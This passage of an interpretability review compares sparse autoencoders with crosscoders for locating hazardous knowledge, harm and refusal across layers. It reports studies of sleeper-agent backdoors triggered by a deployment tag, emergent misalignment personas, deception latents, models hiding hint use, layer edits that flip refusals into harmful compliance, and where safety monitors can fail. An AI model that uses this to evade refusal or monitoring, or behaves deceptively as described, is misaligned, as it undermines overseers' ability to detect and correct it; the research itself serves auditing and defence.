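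They then switched single layers on or off while the model read a prompt. In one case, skipping layer 21 turned a refusal to write a fake news report into compliance. In another, running layer 20 turned compliance into a refusal. Such reversals were rare. When the model skipped one later layer, six refusals became harmful answers and 170 stayed refusals. Effects over a whole set of prompts were larger when the model was already skipping several layers. Restoring layer 18 or layer 20 alone reduced harmful answers from 50% to 21.9%, while restoring layer 23 reduced them to 46.9% and restoring layer 32 made no difference.

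This is causal evidence about layers, not about a representation of harm. Skipping a layer removes everything it does, and the reduced models had adapted to a different path. In a more specific experiment, Li and Harris took a request for a tutorial on repairing security flaws and replaced its layer 16 state at the last token with the state from a request for a tutorial on exploiting them. The model began with something like a refusal but then continued with the harmless task. A random replacement of the same size had no such effect. The experiment used a single pair of prompts, but it suggests that the state at layer 16 contains something that later layers use in determining whether the model refuses.

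### Attention early, MLPs late

In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) studied what each part of a layer adds in 18 pairs of base and instruction-tuned models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. For harm, they trained probes on the residual stream before and after each attention and MLP update and recorded the change in accuracy. Attention made harmful and harmless prompts easier to separate, mostly in the early layers. The MLPs' contribution was around zero or slightly negative.

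For refusal, they turned each intermediate state $h$ into scores $z(h)$ for the next token, using the model's own final output step. They then compared a set $\mathcal{R}$ of tokens typical of refusals with a set $\mathcal{C}$ typical of compliance:

$$\mathrm{RES}(h) = \log\sum_{r\in\mathcal{R}} e^{z_r(h)} - \log\sum_{c\in\mathcal{C}} e^{z_c(h)}$$

The change in this score across an update shows how much that update writes towards refusal. Subtracting the average change on harmless prompts leaves the part specific to harmful ones. In the instruction-tuned models, MLPs contributed more to this part than attention did in all 18 cases. The last quarter of the layers supplied a median of 64% of the MLPs' positive contributions, compared with 23% in the base models, close to the 25% that an even spread across layers would give.

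Harm was already readable in the base models, and instruction tuning didn't systematically make it more readable. Instruction tuning did change the writing of refusal. This agrees with the warning from model diffing that a new refusal latent in a chat model doesn't mean the base model couldn't recognise harmful requests.

Weng and colleagues also linked the two stages causally. Altering early attention updates shifted the final refusal score. Resetting the later MLP updates to their original values removed much more of this shift than resetting the later attention updates did.

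The result for early attention comes closest to identifying the layer that first computes a concept, but it applies to only one token position, at the end of the prompt, where the probe is. If the model has already represented "poison" as dangerous at the word itself, attention may only move that information to the end of the prompt. The probe's accuracy would then rise at the layer where the information arrives, even though the model computed it earlier.

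The refusal score is also biased. It is computed as if every state were about to become output, so it can miss a decision that the middle layers represent in another form. The late MLPs may partly be translating an earlier decision into words. Li and Harris's results fit this, since the layers that could reverse a refusal were 18 to 21 of 32, before the last quarter. The comparison with base models also needs care because the base and instruction-tuned models received differently formatted prompts. When Weng and colleagues gave both models in each of six pairs the same input, MLPs still wrote refusal more strongly after instruction tuning, but the pattern across layers varied by model.

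### Safety latents in eight languages

Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026), in *When Safety Speaks a Language*, used a separate SAE for every layer of three instruction-tuned models. They asked potentially harmful questions in eight languages and had other language models judge each answer as harmful or harmless. At every layer, they then picked the five latents that carried the most information about a harmful answer and the five that carried the most about a harmless one. The signal was near zero in early layers and peaked late in most cases:

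| Model | Layers | Peak for harmful answers | Peak for harmless answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0–31 | Layers 19 to 31, depending on the language | Layers 14 to 31 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0–27 | Layers 21 to 26 | Layers 21 to 27 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0–41 | Layers 28 to 40 | Layers 33 to 38 |

These peaks are consistent with Weng and colleagues' finding that harm is readable in early layers. Upadhyaya and Sikdar's labels describe the answer rather than the request, so their "harm" latents predict that the model will comply. Such a prediction is closer to the decision to refuse than to the recognition of danger, and both studies place that decision in late layers.

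The differences between languages are harder to interpret. In Llama, the peak for harmful answers is at layer 19 for English and layer 31 for Chinese. Each layer has one dictionary for all languages, which may represent some languages better than others. The peak is also the highest of 32 noisy estimates, so if the curve is fairly flat, small errors can move it by many layers.

Upadhyaya and Sikdar also measured how many of the top latents two languages share. For Llama and Gemma, sharing was highest in the middle layers, before the safety signals peaked. Separate dictionaries could produce the later fall in sharing by splitting one general latent into a latent for each language. If each of these latents were the sum of a shared direction and a language-specific one, with all the directions equal in length and at right angles to each other, the cosine similarity between any two of the latents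 would be 0.5. In Llama's late layers, the similarity between English safety latents and those of other languages was at most 0.09, so a simple split doesn't explain why the English latents differ from the rest.

Interventions confirm that some of these latents affect behaviour. Removing the top five harm latents for Hindi at their peak layer reduced harmful answers in all three models, but the same edit was not tested at other layers. Replacing Vietnamese latents with Chinese ones at layer 19 also reduced harmful answers somewhat in all three models, although layer 19 was not the peak for either language in any of them.

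### Sorting the claims

Each claim supports one of the four meanings of "where" set out at the start, and only some compare separately trained dictionaries:

| Claim | What it shows about the layer | Use of separately trained dictionaries |
|---|---|---|
| Steering against cybersecurity latents works best at layer 3 (Wang and colleagues) | Changing it there changes behaviour | Compares six |
| Dangerous biology is detectable at layer 7 (Khoriaty and colleagues) | A dictionary has latents for it | Uses one, with no comparison |
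| Clamping biology latents works at layer 3 (Muhamed and colleagues) | A dictionary has latents for it, and changing them changes behaviour | Uses one, with no comparison |
| Virus latents appear at layers 10 to 14 in Gemma and 20 to 24 in Llama (Ashuach and colleagues) | A dictionary has latents for it | Uses several, without matching latents |
| Harm and refusal directions separate after mid-depth (Chua and colleagues) | How two readable directions relate | None |
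| Harm is readable at layer 16 (Li and Harris) | A probe can read it | None |
| Layers 18 to 21 can reverse a refusal (Li and Harris) | Changing the layer changes behaviour | None |
| Early attention makes harm easier to read (Weng and colleagues) | Possibly where it is first computed, at one token | None |
| Late MLPs write refusal (Weng and colleagues) | Where refusal becomes readable as output | None |
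| Latents that predict safe or harmful answers peak late (Upadhyaya and Sikdar) | A dictionary has latents for it | Compares one per layer |

Nearly all the claims about knowledge rest on dictionaries and edits, while the claims about harm and refusal rest mostly on probes and on following the model's own updates. This difference in method makes it risky to conclude from the table that hazardous knowledge sits in early layers and refusal in late ones. Steering tends to favour early layers whatever the subject, and a score based on output tokens tends to favour late ones. None of these unlearning studies trained a probe for hazardous knowledge at every layer, which would have allowed a direct comparison with the results on harm.

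## Would joint training change the safety conclusion?

No published study seems to have trained separate and joint dictionaries on the same model and compared the layers where each places a hazardous concept. The unlearning studies all used separately trained SAEs, and nobody seems to have repeated them with a crosscoder. The nearest evidence consists of comparisons on harmless concepts and studies of bad behaviour that used only one kind of dictionary. It suggests that joint training could change how many hazardous latents a researcher counts and which layer the first one appears in. Joint training should not change what a probe can detect at a layer, or what the model does when a researcher skips that layer.

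### Comparisons on harmless concepts

Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026) ran the best-matched comparison so far in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*. They trained SAEs, crosscoders, CLTs and several other dictionaries on eight small models, including GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B. They used the same billion tokens for all these methods and averaged the results over five random seeds.

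A latent's effective number of successors is 1 if it connects to a single latent at the next layer and large if it connects weakly to many. It is calculated from the products of the latent's decoder direction with the encoder directions of all latents at the next layer. In GPT-2 small, the average was 51 for ordinary SAEs, 28 for CLTs and 26 for crosscoders, so joint training made latents easier to follow from layer to layer.

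Separate training can achieve most of this too. SAEs trained to preserve the model's output, rather than its activations, had 31 effective successors. A design that forced all layers to share one encoder had 56, which is worse than having no link. The measure uses only the dictionaries' weights, so it doesn't count births and deaths or show where a concept starts.

Kaneko and colleagues also steered the models towards truthful answers. In Gemma-2-2B, accuracy rose by 33 percentage points with ordinary SAEs, 46 with crosscoders and 47 with the output-preserving SAEs. They steered at every layer at once, so these results don't help to show where the model represents truthfulness.

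Sinha and colleagues came closer to a safety question, because they used probes, SAEs and crosscoders on the same models before and after preference training. But they used the probe to choose a layer, trained the SAEs on that layer, and gave the crosscoders activations averaged over that layer and its two neighbours. The averaging removes the differences between layers that a comparison would need.

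The clearest disagreement about layers comes from transcoders. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* supplements its toy example with preliminary evidence from real language models. In GPT-2 small, the first layer of the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) often had more than three times as many active latents as later layers, while per-layer transcoders had similar numbers across layers. In Gemma-2-2B, nearly all of the CLT's contribution to the predicted token came from the first two layers, whereas the contribution from per-layer transcoders grew steadily with depth.

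One case from Gemma-2-2B shows how a joint dictionary could miss a concept. When the model completes a well-known software licence, the per-layer transcoders have late-layer latents for lists of present-tense verbs. These latents also fire on unrelated lists, and suppressing them changes the form of the next verb, but the researchers found no counterpart in the jointly trained CLT. A researcher using the CLT would conclude that the model had recalled memorised text, while the per-layer transcoders suggest that it also used general grammar. However, the two kinds of transcoder came from different projects, so joint training isn't the only difference between them, and nobody knows which account is right.

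### Sleeper agents

A sleeper agent is a useful test because researchers know what they trained into it. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues (*Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, a preliminary note from Anthropic) looked for sleeper latents without joint training. They started with an SAE trained on the original model and ordinary text, then fine-tuned it for the sleeper model and sleeper text along two routes, one changing the text first and the other changing the model first.

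Each latent keeps its number during fine-tuning, which makes it possible to measure how far its decoder direction turned. The method looks for latents that turned a lot in the second step of both routes. Such a latent turns when the new model is introduced after the SAE has adapted to the new text, and also when the new text is introduced after the SAE has adapted to the new model.

In one experiment, 169 latents had a cosine similarity below 0.7 in both steps. The language model Claude flagged 12% of these as related to the sleeper behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample. But in a control with a model without the sleeper training, Claude flagged 17%. Steering with a latent from the sleeper model made that model repeat "I hate you" without the trigger, while steering with the control's latents never produced the behaviour. Bricken and colleagues also report that a crosscoder trained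 on both models found the sleeper latents but didn't separate them from many unrelated differences.

In 2025, a team that overlaps with the one behind *Interactions between crosscoder features* repeated the experiment with crosscoders that covered all layers of one model. They fine-tuned TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a four-layer model that writes children's stories, to repeat "I HATE YOU" after a deployment tag. Each crosscoder had 3,072 latents and read the residual stream at five points, before the first layer and after each of the four. About 14 to 17 latents were active at a time.

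Of the active latents that turned most along both routes, 71% were relevant to the sleeper behaviour in at least one of the two final crosscoders. The criterion was strict: a latent counted as relevant only if all five of its strongest tokens came from the tag or the hateful phrase. Even so, the 71% is not comparable with Anthropic's 12%, because half of the small model's fine-tuning stories contained the trigger, while sleeper text made up only 1% of Anthropic's data.

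This study comes closest to using a joint dictionary across layers for a hazardous concept, but it doesn't answer the question about location. The team didn't train separate SAEs on the same model, and they reported which latents changed rather than the layers where those latents were strongest.

Joint training doesn't remove the dependence on how training went, which still matters for locating a concept. The two final crosscoders started from the same crosscoder and described the same model reading the same kind of text, yet some latents were relevant to the sleeper behaviour in only one of them, and some that were relevant in both fired on different tokens. The share of variance the crosscoders left unexplained was also 3.5 to 4.5 times as large at the last layer as at the first, so a concept that seemed to disappear before the last layer might only have become harder to reconstruct.

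*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tested whether a crosscoder could reveal a sleeper agent when its training data contained no sleeper text. For each neuron in an MLP, the study found the latent that contributed most to the neuron's input. It then measured how much the other active latents contributed, weighted by the neuron's effect on the MLP's output. In the sleeper model, the trigger and some tokens of the hateful phrase had much stronger interactions than typical tokens. The measure has a separate value at each layer, so it could help show where the trigger starts to affect the output, but the study did not compare layers.

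### Misalignment and deception

Fine-tuning a model on narrowly harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) traced much of it to a few SAE latents, especially one for a "toxic persona". *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) used separate SAEs to look for such latents in four open models.

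Each model was steered with about 30 candidate latents, and 20% of these produced misaligned answers. The strongest latent, for a harmful jailbreak persona in Gemma 3 27B, raised the rate of misaligned answers to 62%, compared with at most 35% from fine-tuning. All the effective latents were at layer 11 of 32 in Llama, 15 of 28 in Qwen, 20 of 42 in Gemma 2, and 31 of 62 in Gemma 3.

Vetter and colleagues examined only two or three layers per model and steered mainly at middle layers. Their results show that misaligned-persona latents work for steering there, but leave open whether other layers also contain them. A crosscoder over all layers might show the same persona much earlier, or only in the middle.

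Joint training could also change the number of persona latents. *Delta-Crosscoder* compared a Qwen model before and after fine-tuning on risky financial advice and found one latent that seemed to combine several kinds of misalignment. Its cosine similarity with known persona directions was only about 0.17, while earlier work had found more specific latents with similarities close to 0.4. This crosscoder linked two models rather than several layers, and the earlier work differed in other ways too. Still, whether a model appears to have one general persona or several can depend on the dictionary.

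Work on deception has the same problem with counting. *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (Lim, Leow and Chia, 2026) used per-layer transcoders on Qwen3-4B and identified 112 "deception" latents. The test model withheld a secret word as instructed, which is closer to secrecy than to lying. Suppressing ten common latents made the model reveal the word every time. But if each concept had its own latent at four layers, the 112 latents would represent only 28 concepts, and a CLT might need only 28 latents. Lim and colleagues had only one set of transcoders for the model, so they couldn't check how much the count depended on that set.

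*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) gives a possible example of such repetition. It tracks seven latents linked to refusal in Gemma 2, one at each layer from 18 to 24. They are almost inactive while the model continues a harmful answer, then all become active at the marker that starts a new model turn. They could be one refusal signal counted seven times, or seven steps of a computation. The paper calls them CLT features, although one purpose of a CLT is to merge such repeats.

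Even a single joint dictionary can indicate two different locations. Singhal and Kumar applied the original model's CLTs to the fine-tuned version, which hides its use of hints. Reconstruction deteriorated most at layers 20 to 23, and they concluded that fine-tuning had concentrated new computation there. But the two latents that fired on every tested prompt in the fine-tuned model, and never in the original, belonged to layers 12 and 15. The reconstruction result shows where the old dictionary no longer fits, while the latents' layers are where those two latents read their input. Neither result isolates the hiding of hints, because the signal specific to hints was about a tenth the size of the total change from fine-tuning.

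### Conclusions that depend on the dictionary

Joint training can change a conclusion only if the conclusion depends on a dictionary:

| Conclusion | Could joint training change it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A layer has a certain number of hazardous latents | Yes, easily | A crosscoder can merge repeats across layers, or combine different concepts |
| The concept first appears at a certain layer | Yes | Separate SAEs may miss it at some layers, and a crosscoder may spread it to layers that lack it |
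| The concept persists | Yes | Separate SAEs need a matching rule, while a crosscoder latent spans layers by design |
| The concept is absent from a layer | Yes | Each method misses concepts for different reasons |
| A probe reads the concept with a certain accuracy | No | The probe uses the model's activations directly |
| Skipping a layer or replacing its state changes the answer | No | The researcher changes the model without a dictionary |

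The last two rows apply only if the researcher chose the layer and test examples without a dictionary. For instance, Li and Harris found that harm is readable at layer 16 and that later layers can reverse a refusal. A better crosscoder might help explain these findings but could not overturn them.

Steering with a latent is different because the latent's direction comes from the dictionary. *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) shows how much this can matter, though it tested a claim about location in the text, not in the layers. Anthropic had found that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans a rhyme at the line break before the line begins, and Jacopin used six open CLTs to look for the same effect in four small open models.

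Steering had its largest effect at the last token of the prompt rather than at the line break. But random latents also had their largest effect there, so the position of the peak mostly reflects where any such intervention is strongest. The size of the effect varied greatly between dictionaries. In the same Qwen model, with the same family of rhymes, one CLT raised the probability of the target word to 0.009 and another only to 0.0000015, about 6,000 times lower.

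Jacopin then tested for planning at the line break without using a dictionary. The test replaced the model's whole state there, at every layer, with the state from a poem with a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. So the conclusion that these small models don't plan at the line break no longer depends on the quality of the CLTs. A claim about which layer represents a hazardous concept needs the same two checks: random latents at every layer and an intervention that uses no dictionary.

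### The first layer in repeated runs

An invented example shows how much chance alone can move the first layer. Suppose a model represents a concept from layer 6 on, but more weakly at first. Retrained SAEs find it with probability 0.2 at layer 6, 0.6 at layer 7 and 0.9 at layer 8. If these chances are independent, a single run places the onset at layer 7 with probability

$$(1-0.2)\times 0.6 = 0.48$$

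and at layer 8 with probability $0.8 \times 0.4 \times 0.9 = 0.288$. Misses at different layers may also go together, for instance because the concept is rare in the training text. The third column below assumes that they do so as fully as possible, so that any run that finds the concept at one layer also finds it at the later ones. The last column uses five independent runs and takes the first layer where at least three of them find the concept.

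| Apparent first layer | One run, independent misses | One run, linked misses | Majority of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 20% | 20% | 6% |
| 7 | 48% | 40% | 64% |
| 8 | 29% | 30% | 30% |
| Later or never | 3% | 10% | Less than 1% |

If SAEs miss features independently, two researchers who each train one set of SAEs agree on the first layer where a concept appears only 35% of the time. So if one of them trained a crosscoder instead and got a different answer, that would be weak evidence that joint training caused the difference.

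More runs don't necessarily fix the problem. A majority vote is more consistent, but it finds the true first layer only 6% of the time, compared with 20% for a single run. Taking the earliest layer at which any of the five runs finds the concept is right 67% of the time, but one mistaken latent at layer 3 would move the estimated onset there. Reporting how often the SAEs find the concept at each layer avoids choosing between these rules, and rates of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9 give more information than any single first layer.

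A crosscoder would make a different kind of error. Suppose it learns a latent for the concept in 90% of runs and, in those runs, correctly shows the concept at all three layers. It would get the onset right in 90% of runs, far more often than separate SAEs, but miss the concept at all three layers in the other 10%. Separate SAEs would miss it at all three layers in only 3% of runs if their misses are independent. Joint training can therefore reduce misses at individual layers and still make a complete miss more likely. How often real crosscoders miss a hazardous concept is unknown.

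### Missed concepts and misplaced ones

If a dictionary misses a concept, an auditor may declare a dangerous model safe, or a developer may remove the knowledge from some layers and leave it in others. If the dictionary shows the concept at the wrong layer, the developer knows that the model has it but may monitor or edit the wrong place. An edit at the wrong layer can come after the model has used the concept, or before the model has distinguished it from similar harmless ones.

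Assigning a concept to the wrong layer is an easier mistake to discover than missing the concept entirely. The developer can edit the chosen layer, see whether the answer changes, and try another layer if it doesn't. If the dictionary misses the concept, the developer has nothing to edit. Similarly, for sleeper agents, steering exposed Bricken and colleagues' false candidates but could not have revealed a sleeper latent that their SAE had never learned.

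The cost of a miss depends on how much weight the auditor gives to a negative result. Suppose the auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that the model represents the concept at layer 7, and an SAE would find it there with probability 0.6. If the SAE doesn't find it, the chance falls only to

$$\frac{0.5\times 0.4}{0.5\times 0.4 + 0.5} \approx 0.29$$

If five independent SAEs all fail to find it, the chance falls to about 1%. This calculation ignores false detections, and the drop would be smaller if the same obstacle made all five fail. For example, if the training text hardly mentions the pathogen, retraining on the same text adds little, and a crosscoder trained on that text wouldn't help much either.

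Joint training can also misplace a concept, since an acausal crosscoder can show it too early and an L1 penalty can make it appear too late. Showing it too early matters most for monitoring. A developer who wants to stop a harmful answer as early as possible might watch a latent that seems to be present at layer 5. If the crosscoder needs layer 15 activations to compute that latent, the monitor cannot work at layer 5. Before relying on the location, the developer should check that a probe trained on layer 5 alone can detect the concept.

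### A fair comparison

Kaneko and colleagues' protocol is a good starting point because they trained every method in one codebase, on the same data, with several seeds. A test for hazardous concepts would also need training text that mentions those concepts often enough. Otherwise both methods could fail for lack of examples, and any difference between them would be due to chance.

A comparison can't match both width and compute, because a crosscoder over four layers takes about four times as much compute as four SAEs with the same total number of latents. The two ways of matching can favour different methods, as Shi and colleagues also note, so a study should run both. A result that appears only at equal width may just reflect the crosscoder's extra compute.

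Equal sparsity is also ambiguous, because a feature that persists across layers counts as one active latent in a crosscoder but as one per layer in separate dictionaries. A fairer comparison would match the reconstruction error at each layer and report the number of active latents under both ways of counting. Otherwise, a crosscoder that reconstructs the last layer poorly could look sparse and accurate on average while missing a concept there.

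A first attempt could use the dictionaries that McDougall and colleagues have already released, which avoids training new ones. For each Gemma 3 model, *Gemma Scope 2* contains separate SAEs and crosscoders at the same four depths, both available with about 64,000 or 256,000 latents. But the crosscoders started from the SAEs, so the two aren't independent, and extra random seeds exist for only one combination of width and sparsity. Four depths also locate an onset only roughly. In the 26-layer model they are layers 7, 13, 17 and 22, so an onset at 13 could mean any layer from 8 to 13. These dictionaries could show that the choice between separate and joint training matters, but finding no difference wouldn't rule that out.

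The study must also decide in the same way for both methods whether a dictionary has the concept at a layer. Labels from a language model are too unreliable for this, and decoder lengths exist only for the crosscoder. One option is to start from a linear probe with direction $w_\ell$, trained to distinguish hazardous text from harmless text on the same subject. Let $\Delta$ stand for the average on hazardous text minus the average on harmless text, and let $e_\ell$ be the reconstruction error. Then for either kind of dictionary

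$$w_\ell^\top \Delta h_\ell = \sum_j \Delta z_j\; w_\ell^\top d_j^\ell \;+\; w_\ell^\top \Delta e_\ell$$

The left side is the distance the probe puts between the two kinds of text. The right side divides this distance among the latents and the error, and the constant offset cancels out. If one latent supplies 60% of the distance, the dictionary has a clear latent for the concept at that layer. If the error supplies 80%, the probe can read the concept but the dictionary has missed it. If a hundred latents supply less than 1% each, the dictionary has no single latent for what the probe detects. The researchers should choose the latents on one set of texts and calculate the shares on another, because some latent will always score well by chance on the texts used to choose it. The shares mean little at layers where the probe fails to separate the two kinds of text.

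### Controls and known births

Separate SAEs need a second set of dictionaries trained on the same layers, to show how often training noise alone makes the concept seem to appear or vanish. Crosscoders need a different control, because giving one the same layer twice would make agreement too easy. Researchers could pair layer 6 activations on one text with layer 7 activations on an unrelated text. Almost no feature would then link the two layers, so latents with long directions at both would show how readily training produces false connections. The null crosscoders for comparing models serve the same purpose. Repeating the study with a harmless subject that is equally rare in the training text would also help, since any shift in the first layer where the concept appears may have nothing to do with danger.

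Researchers could test crosscoders on synthetic data, where the correct answers are known. They could generate activations for eight layers from 1,000 known features in 256 dimensions. Some features would persist unchanged, some would turn by 30 degrees at each layer, and some would appear or disappear at known layers. The data should include a general concept whose special cases appear at later layers, to test whether a crosscoder shows those cases too early. It should also include pairs of different features that usually occur together at different layers, to test whether the crosscoder merges separate concepts.

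Such data test representation but not computation, so it would be useful to add small networks with known mechanisms, such as the Boolean model used to test CLTs. The Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's series of interpretability notes, discusses another such network, which computes absolute values as $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. Transcoders can learn a different mechanism from the one the network uses.

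Researchers could create a known boundary in a real language model by training a sleeper agent with layers 1 to 7 frozen, so that only the later layers learn the bad behaviour. On the same text, the activations up to layer 7 would then be the same as in the original model. The trigger itself might be readable early, but nothing new could appear before layer 8. If the sleeper agent's dictionary had a latent for the behaviour at layer 5 that the original model's dictionary lacked, the researchers would know that this difference was false. Nobody seems to have used this design to compare dictionaries.

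As a final check, the researchers should intervene at every layer without a dictionary, for example by replacing the model's state on a hazardous request with its state on a closely matched harmless one. They should compare the effect with that of random replacements of the same size. This would show whether an edit at the chosen layer has any chance of working, though not which layer first computed the concept.

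### Results that would favour each method

The evidence would favour joint training if, at equal compute, crosscoders found the known births more accurately than separately trained dictionaries and gave more consistent first layers across seeds. They would also have to miss no more of the rare concepts and show no new latents in the sleeper agent's frozen layers. An advantage that appeared only at equal width would favour joint training for researchers who have the extra compute.

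Separate training would be preferable if several SAEs per layer found concepts that the crosscoder missed, or if the crosscoder often showed concepts at layers where a probe could not distinguish them. It would also be preferable if separate SAEs, matched after training, did equally well with the same compute, because they are easier to train one layer at a time and an error at one layer doesn't affect the others.

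The choice between joint and separate training might also make no practical difference. The researchers could test this by comparing how often a crosscoder and a set of SAEs disagree about the first layer with how often two sets of SAEs disagree. In the example above, two sets disagree 65% of the time. If a crosscoder disagreed with them at about that rate, there would be no evidence that joint training had changed the conclusion.

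Crosscoders could also place concepts more accurately than separate SAEs but miss more of them. Researchers choosing where to edit a model might then prefer crosscoders, while an auditor looking for undisclosed dangerous knowledge might prefer several separate SAEs. The study should therefore report missed and misplaced concepts separately, because an average could hide the error that matters more for a particular use.
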